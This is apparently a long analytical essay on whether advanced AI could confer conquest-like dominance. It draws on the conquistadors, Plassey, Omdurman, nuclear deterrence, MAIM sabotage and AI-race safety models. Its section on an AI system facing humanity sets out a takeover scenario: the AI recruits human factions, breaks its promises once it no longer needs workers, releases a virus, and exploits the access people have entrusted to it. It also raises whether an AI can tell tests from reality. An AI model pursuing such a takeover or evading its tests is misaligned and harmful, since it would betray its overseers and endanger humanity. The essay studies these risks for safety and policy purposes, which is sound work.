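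The comparison with the Black Death is weaker than it looks, because Europe's neighbours were dying too and no well-armed outsiders with immunity arrived. Kokotajlo's argument from timing is better. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox arrived, and the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies.

Kokotajlo also tried to test himself. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to learn from a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history, gave a confidence level for most of his predictions, and marked the results afterwards. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book, he thought the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. After reading three long histories, he withdrew a caveat he had added to the original essay,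 which limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption.

Registering predictions in advance is good practice, but he judged the results himself against vague criteria, and one reader objected that the book was badly out of date. He also admitted he might have forgotten to look for evidence on one prediction, that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later. Disease may have mattered most in that later period. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 90% in the century after the conquest, while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

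Kokotajlo pointed out that civil war is common, so an attacker who needs one will often find one. That seems right, though the attacker still has to wait for a crisis or cause one.

### The allies' war

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall (2003) disputes the idea that a handful of exceptional men overthrew an empire. One chapter covers the "invisible warriors", the native and African fighters whom the familiar story leaves out. Publishers Weekly's review describes the war, on his account, as in many respects a civil war between natives. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, and they used the Spaniards to do it. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, Restall lists disunity among native peoples as one of five causes of the outcome, along with disease.

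This supports Kokotajlo's account of how conquest works, since he had already said that the conquerors won largely through diplomacy. But it makes the phrase "small group" misleading, because an army of 100,000 or more took Tenochtitlan. The question is why 1,000 of its members ended up in charge.

The same thing happened without an epidemic at Plassey, in Bengal, in 1757. Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000. He had made a secret deal with one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of that army out of the fight. The Company lost about twenty men. It put Mir Jafar on the throne, removed him three years later, and by 1765 had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Plassey is a better precedent for a company coming to rule a country than any of Kokotajlo's three.

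Some critics deny that Cortés and Pizarro conquered much. Restall includes the idea that the Spaniards completed the conquest, which he calls the "myth of completion", among his seven myths. The Spaniards left most local rulers in place, worked through them, and collected tribute by existing methods. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the defenders lost their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. This is a sensible definition, and the Aztecs probably lost that chance in the 1520s. But nobody can identify such a date at the time, and the Maya kept their chance for much longer.

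Winter's *Conquest* draws from Machiavelli the point that holding a country takes different skills from winning it. A conqueror overthrows the old order by force, and must then convince everyone that nobody may do the same to the new one. Machiavelli advised new princes to seem ancient. The Spaniards used a legal formula for this purpose, the Requerimiento of 1513, which told native people that they owed obedience to the Spanish Crown. Conquistadors had to read it out before attacking, but they often did so at night, in Spanish, to sleeping villages, so it can hardly have persuaded the villagers. Keeping the local lords in office probably did far more to secure obedience.

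### How much the weapons mattered

Critics also denied that Spain's advantage was moderate, since the Aztecs had no iron, horses or guns. Kokotajlo replied that the advantage looks moderate on paper, because both armies consisted mostly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and that this is why people underestimate what such an advantage can do. After reading more, he ranked horses as the most important Spanish advantage, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought the boats that Cortés's shipbuilder made for the lake around Tenochtitlan might belong higher. Restall gives most credit to the steel sword, though a reviewer for Times Higher Education thought he underrated cavalry (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*). Armour did not guarantee safety, and many Spaniards swapped theirs for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

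The political scientist Jason Sharman goes much further and disputes the theory of a military revolution. As Kinkel (2019) summarises it in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, the theory holds that between 1450 and 1750, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to raise larger and better-trained armies and to build bureaucracies to run them. In the usual version, these armies and states then conquered the world. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman objects that the Europeans who went overseas went in small bands, without the large armies the theory describes.

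Sharman (2019) argues in *Empires of the weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. In his account, they spread through the Americas with the help of disease, deferred to strong rulers in Asia and Africa, and dominated the sea largely because those rulers cared about land. This weakens the example of Afonso most, because taking ports that governments did not much want does not show that he could have defeated those governments. Kokotajlo also lists the Mughal empire among Portugal's rivals, but it did not exist until 1526, after Afonso's death.

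The economic historian Philip Hoffman defends a technological explanation in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He treats war between rulers as a tournament for a prize of value *P*, such as territory or glory. Each ruler chooses a military effort, *z*, and pays a cost, *c*, for every unit, which is high if his subjects resist taxes. Ruler 1 wins with probability *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂). If both choose as well as they can, ruler 1's effort is

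*z*₁ = *P* × *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)²

and their combined effort is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit costs both rulers 1. Each puts in 25 units, for a total of 50. If one ruler's cost rises to 4, the efforts fall to 16 and 4, for a total of 20. The weaker ruler can now expect to gain only 4 from fighting, so if it costs more than that to keep an army and navy at all, he stays out and there is no war.

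Effort matters because Hoffman assumes that armies learn by fighting. Each unit of effort gives a ruler another chance of finding a better weapon or tactic, and both sides keep the best one found. Progress is therefore fastest when evenly matched rulers fight constantly, tax heavily, rely on gunpowder and can copy each other's improvements. Western Europe met all these conditions for centuries. China often faced mounted nomads, against whom guns were less useful, and Japan stopped improving its guns once the Tokugawa had no one left to fight. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between about 1600 and 1750.

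Hoffman's model explains well why the gap kept widening, but most of the widening came too late to help Cortés, Pizarro or Afonso. Sharman is more convincing on the sixteenth century. The historians give little support to the idea that a small technical lead was enough by itself in 1520, and more to the idea that long competition can produce a lead nobody else can match.

### When the gap became industrial

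In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain sent a few dozen warships and fewer than 20,000 troops against an empire of about 400 million people. One ship, the *Nemesis*, was an iron steamer that could move up rivers against the wind. In January 1841, at Chuenpi, near Canton, the British killed nearly 300 Chinese without losing a man. In the whole war they lost 69 men in battle, though disease killed many more. Estimates of Chinese killed and wounded range from about 7,000 to 20,000. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports and pay 21 million silver dollars, but Britain did not try to rule the country.

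The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, was even more lopsided. On 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's army of about 26,000, with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile, fought some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. About 48 of Kitchener's men were killed, while the Mahdists lost more than 10,000.

Neither victory depended on an epidemic or a kidnapped emperor. Allies still mattered, since about two-thirds of Kitchener's men were Egyptian or Sudanese. A better-equipped army could also lose. In 1883 the Mahdists annihilated an Egyptian force of around 10,000 that carried modern rifles and artillery. At Adwa in 1896, Ethiopia routed an Italian army of nearly 18,000. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik, had spent years buying European guns, some from Italy.

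Anyone who applies this history to AI therefore has to decide which period AI resembles. If AI gives its owner an edge like Cortés's, allies and luck will decide the outcome. If the edge is like Kitchener's, it might decide the outcome within hours, unless the other side has been able to buy the same weapons.

### An AI system facing humanity

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes dominance by whoever gets advanced AI first from loss of control to the AI itself. Kokotajlo had loss of control in mind.

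He thought an AI system could gain an advantage like the conquistadors' without any new physical technology. Better software for flying drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda might be enough. He also pictured a war between humans and other humans advised by AI, which ends with the AI in charge. That part of the comparison holds up, because it does not require a robot army. It is weaker if the defenders have their own AI systems that are nearly as good and still obey them, since the Aztecs had no Spaniards on their side.

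An AI system's advantage in knowledge over us could be greater than Pizarro's over the Incas, who had heard nothing of the Spanish conquest of Mexico. A system that has learned from a large share of everything people have written would know a great deal about us and about how past conquerors won, and we would find it hard to tell what it intended. But people build these systems and can test them thousands of times in invented situations before trusting them, while Atahualpa had no way to rehearse his meeting with Pizarro. How much such tests reveal depends largely on whether an AI system can tell a test from a real situation.

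Human beings are at least as divided as the peoples of Mexico were, so an AI system would have factions to choose allies from. The AI systems might be divided too. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024) notes that Cortés struck early partly because he wanted to be the one who conquered the Aztecs. An AI system that expected to fall behind others might likewise attack before it was strong enough, and would need human collaborators. People might then defeat the first attempt, as the Aztecs nearly did. This assumes that several AI systems are competing and none pulls far ahead suddenly. Even then, the conquistadors fought each other and still won, so quarrels among AI systems might not save us.

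People who collaborated with an AI system would have less to bargain with than the Tlaxcalans did. The Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, but the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status because Spain still needed soldiers, farmers and officials. An AI system would at first need people to run power stations and chip factories. Once machines could do that work, it would have no practical reason to keep its promises.

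Disease is the factor that could be worse for humans facing an AI system than it was for the peoples the Spaniards conquered. The Spaniards happened to be immune to smallpox and did not plan the epidemics. Software cannot catch a human virus, so an AI system that no longer needed human workers could deliberately release one without risk to itself.

The 1973 coup in Chile may be a closer precedent than Mexico. On 11 September, the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, who had made Augusto Pinochet head of the army less than three weeks earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to this coup. The plotters already held the weapons and the trust that went with their posts, so they did not need to invade. Companies and governments are similarly giving AI systems access to their computers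 and their work. The coup suggests that what an AI system can do to us will depend heavily on what we have already entrusted to it. It is not evidence that a small force can beat a large one, since Chile's army was much stronger than anyone who might have resisted it.

### A state with advanced AI facing other states

The comparison fits a powerful state less well, partly because a lead in AI may not last as long. The Aztecs could not learn to breed horses or make steel in two years. A modern government that falls behind in AI can buy chips, hire engineers, study published research or steal a rival's model, much as Menelik bought rifles. Fast diffusion is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would produce a victory as one-sided as Omdurman. Diffusion gives less protection against a lead that grows faster than others can copy it, or one that a government keeps secret until it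 acts.

Governments today also know far more about each other than Atahualpa knew about Spain. They have spies, satellites and embassies, and no country could land an army on another's coast as a complete surprise. AI may make some of this monitoring less effective, because a data centre looks much the same from above whatever is running inside it.

Divided defenders are easier to imagine. Smaller countries might side with the leader in exchange for access to its AI, especially if they feared a neighbour more, as the Tlaxcalans feared Tenochtitlan. They would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off. But they know that the Tlaxcalans ended up under Spanish rule, and they might combine against the leader instead, as defensive realists would expect. Smallpox has no obvious equivalent in this case. A pandemic would threaten the attacker's own people, and a cyberattack might cause chaos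 for days or weeks but would not kill half a population.

If one state did win, surveillance could make its control much firmer than Spain's. The Spaniards relied on local lords partly because they had few officials of their own, and that left room for revolts over several generations. A government that could use AI to read every message and follow every suspect would need fewer collaborators, and the losers might have only months in which to overthrow it.

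The Aztecs also had no way to retaliate against Spain itself, although they could kill Cortés and his men. A state that tried to subdue Russia or China today could lose its own cities to nuclear weapons even if it won every battle, unless AI could reliably stop those weapons from reaching their targets.

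## Whether a lead in AI would become dominance over rivals

To make its rivals obey, a country leading in AI would have to keep or widen its lead, turn that lead into weapons or wealth, and then overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. People who expect dominance usually think AI will speed up AI research so much that the other steps will follow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He thought the chance of anyone gaining one depended mainly on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition took days or weeks, the leader would probably complete it before anyone else began, because the runner-up in past technology races was usually months or years behind. If it took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the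 same time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be decisive militarily. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He compared the possible military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had far more advanced weapons and routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He wanted democracies to build superintelligence first because he thought a dictator who had it could defeat every foreign rival and never fear a revolt at home. He also thought a comfortable lead would let democracies slow down when the work became dangerous.

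The fear of a dictator is a good reason to prefer one winner to another, but it is not evidence that anyone can win. The Gulf War is also a doubtful precedent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

Some forecasters assume that access to AI alone would determine relations between states. They reason that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead can only grow. They expect a race between superpowers to end in one of three ways: one side wins outright, people lose control of AI, or the side that is behind starts a war because it expects to lose. They find the future much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research. Their conclusion rests mostly on the assumption that little else matters, so it depends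 on whether each step from lead to dominance holds.

### Whether the lead would widen

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. The overall gain might be far smaller than those numbers, since experiments still take time and computing power. But even a tenfold gain would fit ten years of progress into one.

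When AI capability grows faster, a lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage in capability, even if the laggard follows the same path. If the leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the laggard's.

| Time for capability to double | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
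| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

The gap would grow from 2.8 to 64 over the six months in which the leader had reached the faster pace and its rival had not, and the rival could still notice and react during that time. A factor of 64 is also hard to translate into power. If it measures the length of job that a system can finish, it is the difference between one hour's work and eight working days. That would matter a great deal to a software company, but nobody knows how much it would help in a war.

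Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. These estimates mostly reflect models that companies have released, and a laboratory's best system may be well ahead of anything the public can use.

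Wildeford and Delaney take the gap as a sign that no country may get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the first country to automate its AI research could leave its rivals far behind, however close they are today. The table's arithmetic supports this, but only if AI research speeds up that much and keeps going. If research runs short of chips or good ideas after a few doublings, the laggard will go through the same doublings and reach the same point a few months later.

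A laggard could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. If capability doubled every month, a theft that cut a six-month lead to two months would reduce the leader's advantage from 64 times to 4. But running a stolen model requires chips, and Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not keep up even with the same models, because it has less computing power. By Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much as China in 2025, so it could run far more copies of a model.

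In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give a country complete dominance, partly because espionage could make its lead brief. They also think racing would bring much more risk of catastrophe than its supporters admit. They conclude that even a selfish government would do better to seek cooperation, perhaps backed by some deterrence. Their argument holds even if spies sometimes fail. The downsides of racing come before the benefits, so a government has reason not to race if it merely doubts that its lead would last.

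### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might not need new weapons to dominate if its economy became large enough. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, asked in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Past leading economies did not come close. Britain industrialised first but never produced more than about a tenth of the world's output.

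Countries that started late could stop falling behind because growth in rich countries settled at a fairly steady rate that latecomers could reach. Davidson worries that growth after AGI could keep accelerating as machines built more machines and research improved them. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so its output is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until output would, in theory, become infinite.

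Suppose the leader has 10 years left and the follower has 11, and the leader is 10% richer. Nine years later, they have 1 and 2 years left, and the leader is twice as rich. Six months after that, it is three times as rich. The follower's growth has sped up every year and it is still exactly one year behind, but it is now much poorer relative to the leader.

Real economies need land, energy and minerals, so they would hit limits long before output became infinite. A country that ran short of these would have to trade for them, which would spread some of the growth to its suppliers. The follower could also catch up once the leader reached those limits. But a country could outproduce the rest of the world combined without getting near infinite output. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and grew 30% a year while the rest grew 3%, it would do so in less than five years. The calculation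 again assumes that nobody copies the leader.

### From designs to weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its enemies in most ways, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once, but could not stop their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise its enemies' nuclear weapons and do as it liked.

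James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would deliver either advantage quickly. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even if an AI system devised a brilliant plan for drone swarms, a country would still have to build factories and work out production. Its army would then have to train people, change its units and settle thousands of details on which its branches disagree. Fearon therefore thinks the biggest military gain may go to whichever country uses AI to reform its defence industry, and that this depends mostly on the country's politics.

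The objection is strongest if people still do most of the work. An AI system that could run factories and control robots would not have to wait for generals to agree. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. Even then, digging foundations and making machine tools would take time, so a rival would probably have longer to respond than the pace of software progress suggests.

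Fearon expects that the first country to use AI well will gain some advantage on the battlefield, as Azerbaijan did when its early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that once several countries have the technology, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. Cyberweapons may also make commanders less sure that their own equipment will work, which would discourage them from starting a war. One exception worries him, in which a country could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

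### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, think the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence lasts. If it does, even the leader in AI will have to limit what it demands from nuclear-armed rivals, but if it doesn't, one state could coerce all the others.

Aschenbrenner expected nuclear deterrence to fail because he thought superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, wrote in a commentary that a country with the only working nuclear arsenal might then demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. The group was unsure whether Aschenbrenner was right.

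Fearon thinks he is very probably wrong. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of success at each of 200 independent steps, all 200 would succeed only 13% of the time. An attacker might survive some failures, but one missed submarine could destroy several cities.

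The target could also make the problem harder once it saw the danger. Fearon lists decoys, codes on paper and missiles that take unpredictable paths. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. A perfect missile defence would encourage enemies to smuggle small bombs into the defended country before a war, as traffickers do with drugs, and Fearon seems to doubt that AI could catch every smuggler. Cyberattacks on command systems might work for a while, but he thinks states could isolate those systems much more thoroughly than they do now.

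Fearon complains that some of the debate resembles Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence could do anything physics permits, he argues, no policy could protect anyone. He adds that racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with that much power. He instead looks for things it could not do, such as predict the result of a general's private coin toss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to imagine, and they cite a comparison to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

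Fearon is more convincing than his critics about the next few steps in AI, because he can name the equipment a first strike would need and they cannot say how superintelligence would replace it. He should be less confident as AI systems exceed human abilities by a wider margin. His argument also assumes that the target would have time to respond. A state that discovered the weakness in its submarines in the same week as its rival could not move them to a lake in time.

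Even a small improvement in the odds that a first strike would succeed could be dangerous. Fearon does not think a leader would launch one outside a crisis, but during a crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. This could lead to a costly arms race in which states add warheads and delivery systems to restore their deterrent.

If deterrence holds, wealth and better armies count for much less. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. The United States, despite its enormous arsenal, has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Even with great wealth, a leader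 in AI would have to consider whether it cared as much about a rival's government as the rival's rulers did.

The American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War is the closest thing to a test of whether a technological lead becomes dominance. From 1945 to 1949 no other country had the bomb, but the United States did not come to dominate the world, and in 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and some fifty in 1948, so its lead in invention had not yet become much of a lead in weapons. It was also unwilling to destroy Soviet cities to get its way. A superintelligent system might build up an arsenal faster, and might give its owner ways to coerce people without killing them.

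### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A rival that did not trust its nuclear deterrent could try to stop the leader's AI project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers already have this option, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

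Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country that is behind in AI has a reason to stop the leader from building superintelligence. It may be at the leader's mercy if the leader controls the superintelligence, and everyone may die if the leader loses control. Knowing that its rival has a reason to intervene, the leader has a reason not to try for dominance. The rival could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the data or code used to train a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and threats against other targets. They think this standoff could delay superintelligence and give states time to agree on inspections.

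They think such attacks are fairly easy today. Hackers could spy on most AI companies through a flaw in office software or a phone. Data centres are too big to hide, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to leave their data centres exposed, although the leader could defend itself more easily in some ways if it hid its work. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The proposal is hard to reconcile with their aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter is also easier for others to enter.

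### What sabotage would require

A state that threatens sabotage must be able to tell when the leader has gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney think this will be much harder than detecting a nuclear missile. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. Developers may also make a model more capable after its main training is over. A leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

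Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that the line does not have to be exact. For example, American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has yet tested how severe an attack would have to be to provoke that response.

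That comparison supports their case less than they suggest. A country knows whether it has blacked out its rival's power grid, but AI research is automated gradually, with no equally clear threshold. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding systems may already show the early stages of this automation, and no government is known to have attacked a laboratory to stop it. Inspectors could give better warning, but Abecassis finds the reasoning circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, yet without inspectors a state may not know when to make the threat.

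Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about whether it requires knowing who carried out an attack. Nuclear deterrence does, because the victim has to retaliate against the right country. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not, because the aim is to disable a project before it succeeds, and the fear of sabotage can deter no matter who carries it out. They are right that an anonymous attack can disable a project. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, and the leader might blame the wrong country.

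An attack on a rival's AI project also has to work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. Developers who find sabotage in a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model and continue. In AI war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese players usually sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

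Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who wrote an early commentary on MAIM, raise a problem that would remain even if sabotage usually worked. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well race. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the government and the project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 5, which is positive until *p* reaches 95%. If racing also brought sanctions or other harm worth 45, it would stop being worthwhile once *p* reached 50%. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on wider punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

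Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop the leader. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and fortifying would reveal its intentions to everyone. This argument supports using sabotage to delay the leader, which is a more modest claim than that sabotage would deter it, and does not address what would happen after the delay.

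### Whether anyone would attack

Countries have often fought to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. He then put more money and people into a secret nuclear programme, so sabotage can make the target try harder. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention the American plans as a sign of how far frightened states may go, but the decision not to act suggests that such states may hold back.

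The obstacles to a preventive attack are greater now because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Citing work on such attacks by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

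Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a leader would believe the threats. An American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, which they read as including a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Firing missiles at a data centre would also violate current international norms, whereas training an AI model is ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms can change, and that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd.

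Delaney later broke the argument into three claims and gave his own estimates. He gave about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60% chance that China, if it did expect this, would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

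These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney admits they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back. A country could also avoid being dominated without attacking, so the 25% is not its overall chance of avoiding domination. China, for example, might never attack because it had kept up or because it trusted its nuclear weapons. The estimates are most useful for showing that sabotage is a serious possibility but not a dependable one.

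Other proposals rely less on last-minute attacks. Abecassis would set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or the size of data centres, which outsiders can see more easily than a model's abilities. These limits would delay some useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that rivals show restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient at home, instead of threatening preventive war. A more resilient country would have less reason to strike in a panic.

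### What middle powers can do

Sabotage is mostly an option for great powers. Russia is a strong candidate to attempt it, since it has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons but little hope of competing in AI. Brazil and Indonesia could not credibly threaten an American data centre, and neither has nuclear weapons to help it resist demands from a country that leads in AI.

Matching the leaders would be very expensive. Segal counts forty notable AI models from American developers in 2024, fifteen from Chinese developers and three from Europeans. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become strong in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. They also hope that using AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it, and the slow spread of electricity gives them some encouragement. But if AI begins to improve itself, Segal thinks they may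 never catch up, and a company that controls the best models could cut off a weaker country in a dispute over tax.

Weaker states could join one of the superpowers and hope that it wins, which some forecasters call the vassal's wager. The wager succeeds only if the superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the ally can't enforce any promise the superpower made, as the Tlaxcalans discovered after helping Spain defeat the Aztecs. The wager looks better if AI progress is slow, because the superpower will still need its ally's bases, markets and votes.

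Fearon's argument suggests another option, building nuclear weapons, though few governments would welcome it openly. If a small nuclear arsenal can protect North Korea from the richest countries in the world, Japan or South Korea might decide that one could protect them from a country with superintelligence. But each new arsenal would add another way for a nuclear war to start.

The middle powers have more influence as a group, particularly over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce a large share of those chips. Germany and Japan supply essential lenses and chemicals. Together these countries could make their help conditional on inspections or a share in the benefits, though several depend on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to defy it. They would also have to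 act early, because they will lose this leverage once the leading country's AI can make what they supply.

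## Why competitors would spend too little on safety

Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of how far rivals would cut safety to win an AI race, whether or not a lead would bring dominance. The models leave out most of politics, but they show which assumptions make a race dangerous and what would have to change to make it safer.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the simplest of these models. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

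A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. So *e* is how much better off the winner is than the loser, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. The teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the runner-up trails by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with safety below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − *D*, so winning is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the runner-up gets 1 − *e*, so losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up prefers to lose if

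*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut corners and overtake it.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader can maintain 0.6, and the risk drops to 40%. Engineering skill is the same in both cases, but the runner-up minds losing less when *e* is lower, so it is easier to deter from risking a disaster to win.

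Both teams would gain from a binding promise of complete safety. At *e* = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the promise were not binding and the leader kept it, the runner-up could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The fish farmers face the same problem with their filters, except that here one cheat may be enough to ruin everybody.

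### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what each team knows. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table gives the risk of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Winner's advantage (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
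|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

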